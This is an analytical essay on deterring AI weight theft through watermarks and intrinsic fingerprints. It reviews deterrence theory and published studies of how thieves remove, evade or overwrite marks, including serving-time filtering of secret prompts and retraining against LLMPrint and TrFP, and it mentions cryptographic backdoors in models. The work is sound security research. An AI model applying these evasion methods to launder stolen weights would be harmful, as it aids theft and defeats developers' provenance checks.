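# Deterring the theft of AI model weights with marks that must stay secret

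## How a mark in model weights could deter a thief

Developers of AI models can use a mark to recognise stolen copies of a model. The mark may be a pattern that the developer hides among the numbers that make up the model, or an existing peculiarity that the developer has measured. When a suspicious model turns up, the developer checks it for the mark to learn whether it is a copy and, with some marks, which copy. Marks may also deter theft, since a thief who expects the mark to expose the theft may decide not to steal. Deterrence depends on what thieves believe about the mark, but developers have strong reasons to keep thieves from learning about it.

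### What a thief takes

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a fixed series of multiplications and additions and a very large set of numbers used in them, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model turns a prompt into a useful answer. In the largest models, the weights fill terabytes of storage.

The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to secure model weights and called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, because they are the product of everything expensive about building a model, including the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run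 it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 English words. The architecture is the way the model's calculations are arranged, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The thief can then run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on paying customers.

No one can recall a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The developer can still try to find out where a leaked copy came from and who is using it, and marks in the weights can help with this.

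### Kinds of mark

Some marks can be read only with access to the weights, which researchers call white-box access. Others can be detected from the model's answers alone, which is called black-box access. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and also sorts methods by whether the developer inserted the mark. A watermark is a mark that the developer inserts and later checks for with a key, which is a set of secret values, such as positions or prompts, specific to that model or copy. An intrinsic fingerprint is present in the trained model without being inserted. The developer measures it in both the original and the suspect model and checks how closely the results agree. Watermarks and intrinsic fingerprints can each be white-box or black-box, so there are four types of mark.

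| | Read from the weights | Read from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Watermark** (inserted) | A coded message spread over chosen weights | A secret prompt that draws a preset reply |
| **Intrinsic fingerprint** (already there) | Properties of the weights that stay the same when someone reorders them | Odd prompts to which this model replies in a way that unrelated models do not |

Liu and colleagues give concrete examples of what the table describes. A thief can reorder the units inside a model's layers without changing what the model does, which defeats a simple number-by-number comparison of the weights. A fingerprinting method called HuRef avoids this problem by computing quantities that stay the same whatever the order. Another method, TRAP, tests the suspect model's outputs. It searches for a string of characters that makes the target model give one predetermined answer but makes other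 models give incoherent or divergent ones. Instructional fingerprinting is a watermark despite its name, because the developer trains the model on secret pairs of prompts and replies. The developer later tries those prompts on the suspect model.

Surveys differ in what they call a "fingerprint". *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for all four boxes of the table, whereas Liu and colleagues use it only for marks that nobody inserted. Both surveys distinguish model marks from text watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's output used to show where a text came from. The software that picks each word as the model runs often adds the text watermark. A thief who runs the stolen weights with new software avoids that kind of watermark, so it offers little protection against theft unless the developer has trained the pattern into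 the weights.

Marks read from a model's weights are more dependable than marks read from its answers. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes a new black-box method (one that uses only answers), this is because weights are stable and particular to a model, while answers vary from one run to the next. But checking the weights requires access to the suspect's model file, so these marks are useful against fewer thieves. A thief who posts the model online makes the weights available, but one who sells access to it reveals only its answers, and one who uses it privately reveals neither.

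A mark of any kind is useful only if the developer can still detect it after whatever the thief has done to the copy. Liu and colleagues distinguish ordinary handling from deliberate attack. Ordinary handling includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines). A deliberate attack alters the model to remove the mark or forge one. They measure removal by the share of true copies that the check misses after the attack, and forgery by the share of unrelated models that it wrongly accepts. Ordinary handling and deliberate attack need separate tests, because a mark that survives fine-tuning may not survive an attacker who is looking for it.

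### A forensic watermark, step by step

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, designed a white-box watermark specifically to address theft. It is meant to let a developer who finds a stolen model determine when and where the theft occurred, then fix the security weakness and take legal action.

The method starts with a 128-bit message, called the payload, that records an exact time and a place of origin, such as a data centre or a server. Two copies of the same model on two servers can therefore carry different payloads.

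An error-correcting code then adds redundant bits, called check bits, so that whoever reads the message later can repair some damage to it. The code belongs to a standard family called BCH codes and works in blocks of 511 bits. Each block holds 447 message bits and 64 check bits, which are enough to correct about seven wrong bits.

Next they scatter the coded bits over randomly chosen weights, nudging each weight up or down by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer (how widely they vary) and R is the number of weights chosen. This size follows from how one reads the mark. Suppose R weights carry a single bit. The reader, who knows which weights they are and which way each nudge should go, adds them up, flipping the sign of those that should go down. For a given nudge size, the nudges add up in proportion to R, while the natural variation of the weights partly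 cancels and grows only as √R. Dividing by √R therefore keeps the nudges' total at six standard deviations of the noise, however large R is. With 10,000 weights, each nudge is only 0.06 of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice by looking at a single weight.

The last step protects the mark against fine-tuning. Training moves weights along a direction called the gradient. Brown and colleagues compute this direction once, on one batch of ordinary text, and remove the part of the mark that lies along it. Later training tends to move the weights at right angles to the mark, which leaves the mark mostly intact.

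With the weights and data already loaded, computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip first sold in 2020. To see whether the mark survived further training, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens at a wide range of training speeds. Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole payload. This is at least plausible, because the payload and check bits come to 192 if one leaves out the empty message positions in the block, and 3 per cent of 192 is just under six, which is within what the code can repair.

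This result is good evidence that the mark survives when a thief adapts the model for some purpose without thinking about marks. Its main limitation is that Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal, as they state plainly, so it is no evidence either way about a thief who tries to remove the mark. They also marked only one matrix of weights, assuming that others would behave similarly. They fine-tuned the model on only 1.2 million tokens, or about 900,000 words, and a thief with a serious use for the model might train it on far more.

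Even if the mark survives, its payload identifies only the server that a copy came from, not who took it. If the thief was an insider, this may be nearly enough, since a limited number of people had access to that server at the time. If the thief was an outside group, the developer must identify the culprit by other means, probably starting with whoever is running the copy.

### Denial and punishment

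Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) defines deterrence as dissuading people from an act by making them believe it will harm them more than it benefits them. Writers on strategy, usually citing Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), distinguish two main kinds. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to penalize the attacker afterwards. Nye adds two more for the online world, entanglement (the attacker depends on the victim and would suffer too) and norms (the attacker would lose standing), but marks have most to do with punishment.

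Locks, encryption and limits on how much data may leave a building work by denial, but a mark does not stop a thief from taking the weights or using them. If a mark deters theft, it does so because the thief expects to be traced and to face consequences. It arguably also denies the thief some of the model's value, since anyone who fears exposure will hesitate to publish the model or sell access to it. That loss might be large for a criminal group, but it would matter little to a state that wanted the model for its own laboratories.

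The best evidence on punishment as a deterrent comes from criminology. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and sentencing, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. Making long sentences longer seems to add little. In Richmond, Virginia, a programme that threatened felons who used guns with much heavier federal sentences had no apparent effect on gun homicide. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more, cut arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent, but the added years in prison probably far outweighed the benefit. By contrast, in a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the near-certain prospect of a short spell in jail got many of them to pay. Nagin infers that a punishment has to be unpleasant to deter people but need not be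 extreme.

None of these people worked for an intelligence service, so the finding may not apply to thieves who do. Still, it gives a reason to look first at how likely the thief thinks they are to be traced, and then at the penalty.

### What the thief has to believe

Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment is itself a product of conditional probabilities: the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction given arrest, and so on. The same can be done for stolen weights, although what follows is an adaptation and not a formula from the deterrence literature. Before tracing can hurt the thief, four things must happen in turn:

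- the copy carries a mark (probability *m*);
- the mark survives what the thief does to the copy (*s*);
- the copy surfaces and somebody checks it (*c*);
- other people accept the match and act on it (*a*).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The thief's overall estimate of being traced, with consequences, is then

*p* = *m* × *s* × *c* × *a*.

A thief gains *B* from the weights and loses *L* if traced, whether through prison, sanctions, a lost job or public embarrassment. A thief who compares only average gains and losses will hold back when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. This assumes that the thief keeps the gain even after being traced, which fits weights because nobody can take them back.

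A thief might be fairly sure that the developer marks its models (*m* = 0.9), give the mark an even chance of surviving (*s* = 0.5), think it rather unlikely that anyone will ever check the copy (*c* = 0.3), and expect a match to be believed and acted on (*a* = 0.8). Then *p* = 0.108, and the loss must be more than about 9.3 times the gain for the theft to look like a bad idea. These guesses are on the whole generous to the developer, yet they still give the thief roughly an 89 per cent chance of avoiding the loss.

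If *m* falls to 0.3 because the thief doubts that there is any mark, and nothing else changes, *p* drops to 0.036 and *L* must exceed about 28 times *B*. The watermark in the weights may be the same in both cases, and just as hard to remove. Each of the other rows below changes one factor from the starting case.

| The thief's beliefs | *m* | *s* | *c* | *a* | *p* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
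| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.108 | 9.3 × *B* |
| Doubts that a mark exists | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 28 × *B* |
| Thinks the mark indestructible | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.216 | 4.6 × *B* |
| Means to keep the copy private | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.018 | 56 × *B* |

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic; nobody has measured such probabilities for the theft of weights. Because the factors multiply, *p* can never be larger than the smallest of them, so a developer gains little by perfecting one factor while another stays low. The indestructible watermark in the third row only doubles *p*. The thief in the last row, who plans to run the model privately, cuts *p* to a sixth without altering the mark. That thief resembles a state intelligence service, the kind of thief developers have most reason to fear.

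The formula oversimplifies in two ways. It treats doubling *L* as equivalent to doubling *p*, but Nagin's evidence suggests that doubling *L* deters most offenders less. It also counts the loss only at the end of the chain, whereas Nagin notes that each stage of being caught harms the offender in its own way. An arrest can ruin a reputation even if no conviction follows. A company merely suspected of running a stolen model may lose customers long before anyone proves the match in court.

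Two incidents from 2024 show how much deterrence depends on the final link and on the size of *L*. In January of that year, an anonymous user posted a strong language model under the name "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* (2024), Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer had leaked an old Mistral model, in a version that was quantised "and watermarked". The marked copy was therefore available for anybody to check. Mensch responded publicly on the page hosting the files, suggesting that the poster might consider giving credit. VentureBeat did not report whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer, or whether the employee faced any consequences. A thief reading the news would have learned that Mistral marked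 its models, but would have seen little sign that the leak had consequences.

The other incident involved a model that was free to use under licence. Xu and colleagues recount that a team released a model called Llama3-V, which was derived from another group's MiniCPM model without proper credit. After public scrutiny, the team acknowledged the violation and withdrew its model. The penalty was embarrassment, which was enough to sway researchers with reputations to protect but would matter less to an anonymous thief.

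All four factors, and *L* as well, are the thief's beliefs. *Deterrence: Some Theoretical Considerations*, an older essay on crime, argues that people act on the risk they perceive, and that their estimates need not be accurate. A thief may believe in marks that do not exist, in which case the developer gets deterrence without making any. Or the thief may dismiss a mark that works very well, and then the developer learns where the copy came from but has not prevented the theft. Changing a thief's beliefs may also not be enough. Nagin describes a survey of young American men whose estimate of their chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, with no convincing sign that they offended less. If beliefs about marks work in the same way, a slight rise in *p* would not change what most thieves do.

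A developer could show thieves the evidence, but it would then face a problem that governments already know from tracing hackers. Nye observes that defenders benefit because attackers can never be sure how good the other side's forensics are, but that the public may want proof before it supports retaliation, and that disclosing forensic methods can destroy their value for future cases. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the United States blamed North Korea but at first avoided saying in full how it knew, and technically minded people were openly sceptical. Their doubts eased only after a press leak suggested that American agencies had access to North Korean networks, which exposed a sensitive source of intelligence.

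A developer with a mark is in much the same position, and faces the problem before any theft. Secrecy helps the mark survive, because a thief who does not know how it works does not know what to change to remove it. But secrecy also leaves the thief little reason to believe that the mark would survive, or that it exists at all.

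## What has to stay secret: the existence of a mark, the scheme or the key

A developer can keep three things about its marks secret: their existence, the scheme and the key. Hiding their existence means that nobody outside knows whether its models carry any marks. The scheme is the method for inserting or measuring marks and later checking for them. In the watermark that Brown and colleagues designed, the scheme is to nudge scattered weights and later add them up, and the key is the list of chosen weights with the direction of each nudge. Brown and colleagues published the scheme, so a developer who adopted it would rely mainly on keeping the key secret.

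How much a developer can safely tell thieves depends on whether the mark's existence, its scheme or only its key must stay secret. If only the key must, the developer can publish the scheme, let outside researchers attack it and point thieves to the results. If the scheme must stay secret too, thieves have little evidence beyond the developer's word that the mark works. So far, several marks read from the weights or from a model's inner workings have survived small tests against attackers who knew the scheme, but most marks read from a model's answers have not.

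### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long preferred to keep only the key secret. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. A system's design is hard to keep secret because many people design, build and operate the system, and any of them may reveal how it works, or a spy may find out. Far fewer people need to hold the key, and they can replace it quickly. Publishing the design also lets friendly researchers find its faults before an enemy does.

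Marks are harder to protect than encrypted messages. An eavesdropper has to recover a message's contents and gains nothing by scrambling it further, whereas a thief can defeat a mark by damaging it without ever reading it, as long as the model still works. The thief can also keep altering the copy for months unobserved. *AttnDiff* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint read from inside a model, assumes a thief who can retrain the model, cut parts out of it, merge it with other models, or train a model of a different design to imitate it.

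Replacing a leaked key is also less useful for marks. The developer can give its next model a new key, but the stolen copy keeps the old one. If the developer can query a suspect model only through an online service, it has to send its secret prompts to the people it suspects of theft to check for the mark.

Unlike a codebreaker, who can tell that a key is right because the message makes sense, a thief without the key cannot run the developer's check and so cannot be sure that the mark is gone. This doubt may be the most useful thing that a secret key provides for deterrence.

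### A test of hidden schemes in 2000

The music industry once tried hiding the scheme as well. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record and technology companies, invited the public to break four audio watermarks it was considering for protecting recorded music. It gave contestants about three weeks and did not tell them how any of the watermarks worked.

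For each watermark, contestants received one song in both marked and unmarked versions, and a second song in its marked version only. They had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound, and could use an online checker to see whether they had succeeded. Researchers from Princeton, Rice and Xerox reported that they had defeated all four watermarks, though the organisers disputed how complete the success was. The team had worked out much of what the watermarks did by comparing the two versions of the first song, and in one case they found a description of a similar technique by searching patents.

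A thief who has stolen a model's weights will usually lack two things the SDMI contestants had, an unmarked version for comparison and a checker, so a hidden scheme for marking weights would not necessarily fall in three weeks. Still, the episode shows that keeping quiet about a scheme is not enough to hide it. A developer would also have to keep thieves from getting an unmarked copy, or two copies with different keys, and would have to take account of what its patents disclose.

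### Marks read from answers, with the scheme public

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested schemes whose developer follows Kerckhoffs's principle and hides only the key. They attacked ten published schemes, all of which identify a model from its answers. In their tests, the thief has the weights, offers the model as an online service, and knows how the scheme works but not the random choices behind the owner's keys. They assumed the thief has no other model of equal quality, because otherwise the thief would have little reason to use the stolen one. The owner sends secret prompts through the service, and the researchers counted how often this check failed.

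The attacks made the mark fail on every prompt for eight of the ten schemes. It failed on 94 per cent of prompts for EditMF, which plants invented facts in the model, and on 65 per cent for the last scheme, which trains the model to leave a statistical pattern in its answers on one subject. The model stayed useful, as the attacks generally lowered its average score on four standard tests by less than a tenth, and some barely lowered it.

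These are the thief's best results, and some of them depend on a strict check. When the owner accepted the expected reply anywhere in the answer, evasion was about 90 per cent for FPEdit and 95 per cent for Chain and Hash, two of the eight schemes. EditMF did better on a model from the Llama family. The owner could ask each question in several wordings, and the thief evaded only about 70 per cent of the checks.

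The ten schemes share several weaknesses. Many train the model to recite a fixed reply, and the check depends on seeing that reply nearly word for word. A model is also unusually confident in a reply it has memorised, which makes the reply stand out from ordinary answers. Some schemes use test prompts that look like gibberish, unlike anything a customer would type. The statistical pattern tends to leak into answers on other subjects, where a thief can study it. A thief can exploit these weaknesses without knowing any of the secret prompts in advance.

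At least one of the weaknesses is hard to fix. A developer could make the mark harder to spot by training the replies in more gently, so that the model assigns them a lower probability, but Nasery and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the model for ordinary reasons is then more likely to erase them.

Hiding the scheme would probably have protected these marks only in part. Nasery and colleagues tailored each attack to its target, so a thief who did not know the scheme would have to guess. But there are only four broad weaknesses, and a cautious thief might try to exploit all of them at once. That could damage the model's usefulness more than a single tailored attack would. Nasery and colleagues attacked the schemes one at a time, so their results do not show how much more.

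The owner can also sometimes detect theft when the thief evades the mark on most prompts. The thief evaded the statistical pattern, for example, on 65 per cent of prompts. The owner counts a prompt as a match when the pattern in the answer would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. If the test is well calibrated, 100 prompts to an unrelated model should produce about one match, while the attacked model would still produce about 35. An owner who could keep asking would therefore have very strong evidence. The researchers note that the thief's best response would be to work out which subject the owner was asking about and block it.

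For theft, it matters more that these attacks work while the model is being served. The thief's software filters suspicious prompts or steers the model away from suspicious replies, without changing the weights. If the file later leaked, or the police seized it, the owner could run the model without that software, and the secret prompts should work again. The results also don't cover marks read from the weights themselves, which Nasery and colleagues left for future work.

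### What each extra piece of knowledge is worth

Most studies fix how much the attacker knows. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied this in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, so their experiment is the most direct test of what has to stay secret.

Their scheme, LLMPrint, is an intrinsic fingerprint read from a model's answers. The owner picks 300 pairs of words, such as "cat" and "dog", and for each pair searches for a prompt that makes the model only slightly more likely to begin its answer with one word than with the other. Each preference gives one bit of a 300-bit fingerprint. The owner then gives the suspect model the same prompts and counts how many bits agree. Hu and colleagues set the threshold for suspicion at 1.64 standard deviations above the average agreement of 13 unrelated models, a level that about one unrelated model in twenty should exceed. Such close preferences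 differ from model to model but mostly survive fine-tuning. When the service reveals the probability of each word, LLMPrint correctly identified 95.6 per cent of 90 further-trained versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and wrongly flagged none of 373 unrelated models.

Next they took models that LLMPrint had correctly recognised and retrained them to escape it, with three levels of knowledge.

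| What the thief knows | Stolen models still recognised |
|---|---|
| The general method only | 96.7% |
| The method, its settings and the fixed opening of every prompt, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Everything, including the word pairs and prompts | 0% |

The result in the bottom row is expected, because a thief who knows the key can train the model to reverse every preference. The middle row is the one that matters by Kerckhoffs's standard, and the fingerprint largely fails there, with five models in six escaping even though the keys are still secret. Hu and colleagues regard this thief as better informed than a real one would be, and they conclude that LLMPrint is strongly robust. The top row supports that conclusion much better than the middle row does. Hu and colleagues don't report how well the retrained models still worked, so the models that escaped may have worked less well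 than before.

One reason for the failure may be the small pool of keys. The published word list has 20 categories of 20 words, and both words in a pair come from the same category, which allows at most 3,800 pairs. A thief who drew 300 pairs from that pool would expect to match about 24 of the owner's, only 8 per cent of the fingerprint, so the retraining probably also affected pairs the thief had not guessed. A developer could choose words from a much larger vocabulary and treat the settings as part of the key, with different ones for each model. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would be enough.

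### Marks that survive a published scheme

Marks that the owner reads from inside a model can require less secrecy. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite Kerckhoffs's principle, publishing their scheme and keeping only the test texts secret.

The scheme, TrFP, is an intrinsic fingerprint. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which slightly changes the model's internal numbers. TrFP feeds 200 texts through the model and records how strongly each layer changes those numbers, how that change differs from one layer to the next, and how far the numbers have moved from their starting values. These measurements are similar for a model and its copies or descendants, but not for unrelated models. Two models count as related if their similarity score is at least 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Among 56 models from seven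 families, TrFP correctly classified all 770 pairs that the researchers compared.

Tang and colleagues then trained two stolen models to evade the fingerprint, using full knowledge of the scheme but a different set of 200 texts. The similarity fell quickly towards −1 on the thief's own texts, so the thief would have thought the mark was gone, but it stayed above 0.5 on the owner's secret texts throughout the 1,000 steps of training. Stronger attempts at evasion lowered the similarity on the secret texts only a little more and badly damaged the model.

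This is close to what a developer would want, because it can describe the scheme in full and the thief's own tests give misleading results. But the trial was small. The larger of the two models had seven billion weights, and a determined thief could train for longer on many more texts from many more sources. Keeping the texts secret clearly matters too, since the thief easily defeated the fingerprint on texts they knew. A developer who took its texts from a well-known public collection, as the researchers did, would be taking a risk.

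Some intrinsic fingerprints use no secret key. *SELF* (2025) computes its fingerprint from the weights in the part of the model that relates words to one another, so any thief can compute it too. Its tests assumed a thief who knew which weights and layers the owner would measure. The attacks made the model much less useful but hardly changed the fingerprint. A plausible reason is that an intrinsic fingerprint is part of what the model has learned, whereas a watermark is an addition the model doesn't need. If so, a thief cannot change the fingerprint much without undoing some of the training that made the model valuable.

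*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares weights directly, after undoing any reordering. Its method correctly classified all 60 related and all 90 unrelated pairs of models in the test, taking less than 30 seconds per pair on a gaming graphics card. The related models had gone through six kinds of later development, including long further training and pruning, which removes parts of a model. All six are ordinary ways to modify a model, so the perfect score is much weaker evidence that the fingerprint would survive a thief who deliberately tries to defeat it.

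Other fingerprints fail even when the thief knows nothing about them. Tang and colleagues tested ICS, an older method that, like HuRef, relies on quantities that stay the same when somebody reorders the model. On a version of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of mostly computer code, its similarity score fell from nearly 1 to under 0.02. The model's developers wanted to improve its programming, not to hide its origin. Keeping such a mark secret doesn't protect it from heavy retraining, which a thief with a lot of computing power may do anyway.

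Watermarks in the weights can also follow Kerckhoffs's principle. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, AAAI 2026) presents a scheme called NeuralMark. The owner creates a 256-bit watermark by putting a secret key through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any input into a string of bits and can't practically be reversed. The same bits determine where the watermark goes. The owner repeats them along a list of weights and selects the weights that line up with a 1, which is about half. Four rounds of this leave about a sixteenth of the list, and the owner trains the watermark into averages of those weights.

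A thief who knows the scheme can try to overwrite the owner's watermark by inserting another. But the thief's key selects a different sixteenth of the weights, which on average includes only one in sixteen of the weights the owner marked. To claim a model, the owner needs 88.29 per cent of the bits to match, and a forger using another key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of reaching that level.

The main test used a small image classifier. Even when the thief gave the new watermark 1,000 times the usual emphasis in training, every bit of the original survived, whereas the three older schemes in the comparison dropped to between 50 and 59 per cent, roughly what guessing would give. Changing the weights in bigger steps did more harm:

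| Size of training steps | Bits of the original watermark that match | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 93.7% |
| 0.005 | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 75.2% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the thief cannot remove the watermark without ruining the classifier. That is true of the settings they tried, but the settings in the last two rows, 0.01 and 0.1, are far apart. At 0.01, the watermark is only four percentage points above the threshold, and the classifier has lost only two points of accuracy. A thief might find a setting between the two that pushes the watermark below the threshold with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

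They also assume that the thief has little computing power, because a thief with plenty could train a model from scratch. This is reasonable for a small criminal group but less convincing for a state, which might have the computers without the data or know-how behind the best models. They showed that GPT-2, an early language model, could carry the watermark, but they ran these removal tests on image classifiers, so the results provide little evidence about language models many thousands of times larger.

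### Keys that wear out

When an owner checks a suspect model through an online service, the service's operator sees the prompt and the reply. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore assume that each secret prompt becomes public, and useless, once the owner has tried it. To give the owner many prompts to use, they trained 24,576 pairs of prompts and replies, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes allowed, into Llama-3.1-8B without much loss of quality. Their method, Perinucleus, chooses replies that are sensible but uncommon, so the model does not have to learn thousands of absurd ones.

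How long would such a supply last? Nasery and colleagues derive a limit on false accusations. If the owner tries *M* prompts and claims the model when more than *m* replies match, the chance of wrongly accusing an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/*k*)²),

where *k* is the number of uncommon replies from which the owner randomly chose each secret one. They used *k* = 3, so an unrelated model should match no more than a third of the time. When they inserted 8,192 pairs, over 60 per cent survived fine-tuning. An owner who tried 100 prompts on a stolen and fine-tuned copy could therefore expect about 60 matches, and the formula puts the chance of an innocent model doing as well at less than one in a million. At 100 prompts a time, the 8,192 pairs would last for about 81 checks.

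Having many keys also helps against thieves who have several copies. If each copy has its own secret prompts, thieves can run the copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the outputs disagree, much as the SDMI contestants compared two versions of a song. Nasery and colleagues give each prompt to a random selection of copies, so that any small group of thieves will have some prompts in common and won't notice them, because their copies give matching answers. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three colluding thieves, the owner could almost always identify one of the three once each copy had about 500 prompts. Larger groups are much harder to catch. The number of prompts that guarantees success in their proof grows with 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, where K is the number of thieves, so going from three thieves to five multiplies the number of prompts by more than 700.

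A large supply of keys helps only if each key has to be found separately. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested a partial leak, in which an attacker obtained half the secret prompts and retrained the model to forget them. None of the leaked prompts still worked, but in the two most resistant versions of the scheme the other prompts still produced the expected answer at least 70 per cent of the time in one and at least 80 per cent in the other. A weakness in the scheme itself can defeat every key at once. Perinucleus is one of the eight schemes that failed on every prompt in the attacks on online services described earlier. Its 24,576 keys don't help if the thief's software recognises the replies to all of them.

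In *iSeal*, also presented at AAAI in 2026, Xiong, Wu and colleagues trace the problem to where the secret is kept. They compare earlier methods partly by whether the owner keeps a secret outside the model. In the two earlier watermarks they consider, everything is in the weights, which the thief has. In iSeal, a key of 32 hexadecimal digits sets up a small encoder that scrambles ordinary text, and the owner trains the model to unscramble it. The encoder is never put into the model, so a thief who sees a few scrambled prompts and their solutions cannot make more. The scheme also accepts approximate answers and uses an error-correcting code, so small changes to a reply do not hide the match.

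Xiong and colleagues simulated a thief who learns one prompt and its answer in a lawsuit and passes them to a friend, who trains them out of another stolen copy. The owner's success rate stayed at 100 per cent with iSeal but dropped sharply with the two older watermarks. iSeal also did much better when the thief deleted or replaced words in the replies. But the scheme needs a trustworthy judge and registration authority, because they handle the encoder and choose the texts. It may also share a weakness with the schemes that use gibberish prompts, because scrambled text does not look like a customer's question and a thief's software might refuse to answer it.

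### Theoretical guarantees

Experiments can only show that a mark survives the attacks someone has tried, but theorists have tried to prove more. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries the right secret signal. An owner could use such a backdoor as a mark. One of their constructions works for any classifier, and someone who can only send inputs and see outputs cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. Another stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights, but it works only for certain simple kinds of model. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve.

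An undetectable mark may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser and others, shows that for some kinds of task a defender can neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The method is meant to protect honest users from a malicious supplier, but a thief could use the same idea against an owner's mark. So far the result covers tasks with a convenient mathematical structure, and writing good text is not known to be one of them.

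In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), Miranda Christ and colleagues make small random changes to a model's parameters that leave a detectable pattern in its text. They prove that an attacker with limited knowledge cannot remove the pattern without making the text worse, but the proof does not cover a thief who has plenty of good text and goes on training the model. In their experiments, on models with up to 6.7 billion weights, an attacker who altered the parameters enough to halve the detection rate also drove the quality score to zero. However, Gloaguen and colleagues later found in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that existing watermarks for openly released models did not last through common changes such as fine-tuning and merging.

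### What each kind of mark needs

None of these experiments isolates the value of hiding a mark's existence. The nearest substitute is a test of whether the mark survives ordinary handling, like the one Brown and colleagues ran, because a thief who does not suspect a mark has no reason to attack it. Hiding the mark's existence could matter a great deal for a watermark that survives fine-tuning but not deliberate removal. It will not protect against a thief who takes precautions anyway, and the attacks on marks read from a model's answers took few enough resources that a careful thief might use them on suspicion alone. Secrecy also does not help with intrinsic fingerprints, because every trained model has distinctive features and the methods for measuring them are public.

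The table lists what the owner of each kind of mark has to keep secret. Entries with "probably" are inferred from how the scheme works, and nobody has tested them.

| Kind of mark | What must stay hidden | If the scheme gets out | If the key gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret prompts with preset replies | Key, and preferably the scheme | A thief who runs the service can suppress nearly every reply | The thief can erase the leaked replies; the rest may survive |
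| Statistical pattern trained into answers | Key, and preferably the scheme | The thief can weaken the pattern, though many prompts may still reveal it | The thief can probably suppress it |
| Prompts fitted to the model's existing preferences (LLMPrint) | Key and settings | Little harm from the general idea; most detection lost once the settings are known | All detection lost |
| Scrambled prompts with the encoder kept outside the model (iSeal) | Encoder and its key | Little harm in tests, but the prompts may be easy to recognise | One leaked prompt does little harm; losing the encoder would probably be fatal |
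| Watermark in the weights (NeuralMark) | Key | Little harm in tests on small models | The thief knows which weights to change and can probably remove the mark |
| Fingerprint computed from the weights (SELF, AWM) | Nothing | Little harm in SELF's tests; AWM's scores come from ordinary handling | There is no key |
| Fingerprint read from the model's inner workings (TrFP) | Test texts | Little harm in tests on two models | The thief can train the fingerprint away |

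## Announcing marks without saying how they work

A developer that has to hide its marking scheme can still announce that its models carry marks. Under this policy, called announced-but-undisclosed marking, both the scheme and the keys stay secret. The alternatives are silent marking, in which the developer marks its models without saying so, and full disclosure, in which it publishes the scheme and keeps only the keys secret.

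| | Silent marking | Announced-but-undisclosed marking | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the thief knows** | Nothing from the developer, though the thief may suspect a mark | A mark exists, if the developer is telling the truth | How the mark works, but not the key |
| **Whom it may deter** | Thieves who suspect a mark anyway | Thieves who believe the announcement | Thieves who study the scheme and expect it to survive |
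| **Likely precautions** | Often none | General laundering, aimed at no particular scheme | An attack designed for this scheme |
| **Who can test the mark** | The developer's staff | The staff, and outsiders who agree to keep the secret | Anybody |

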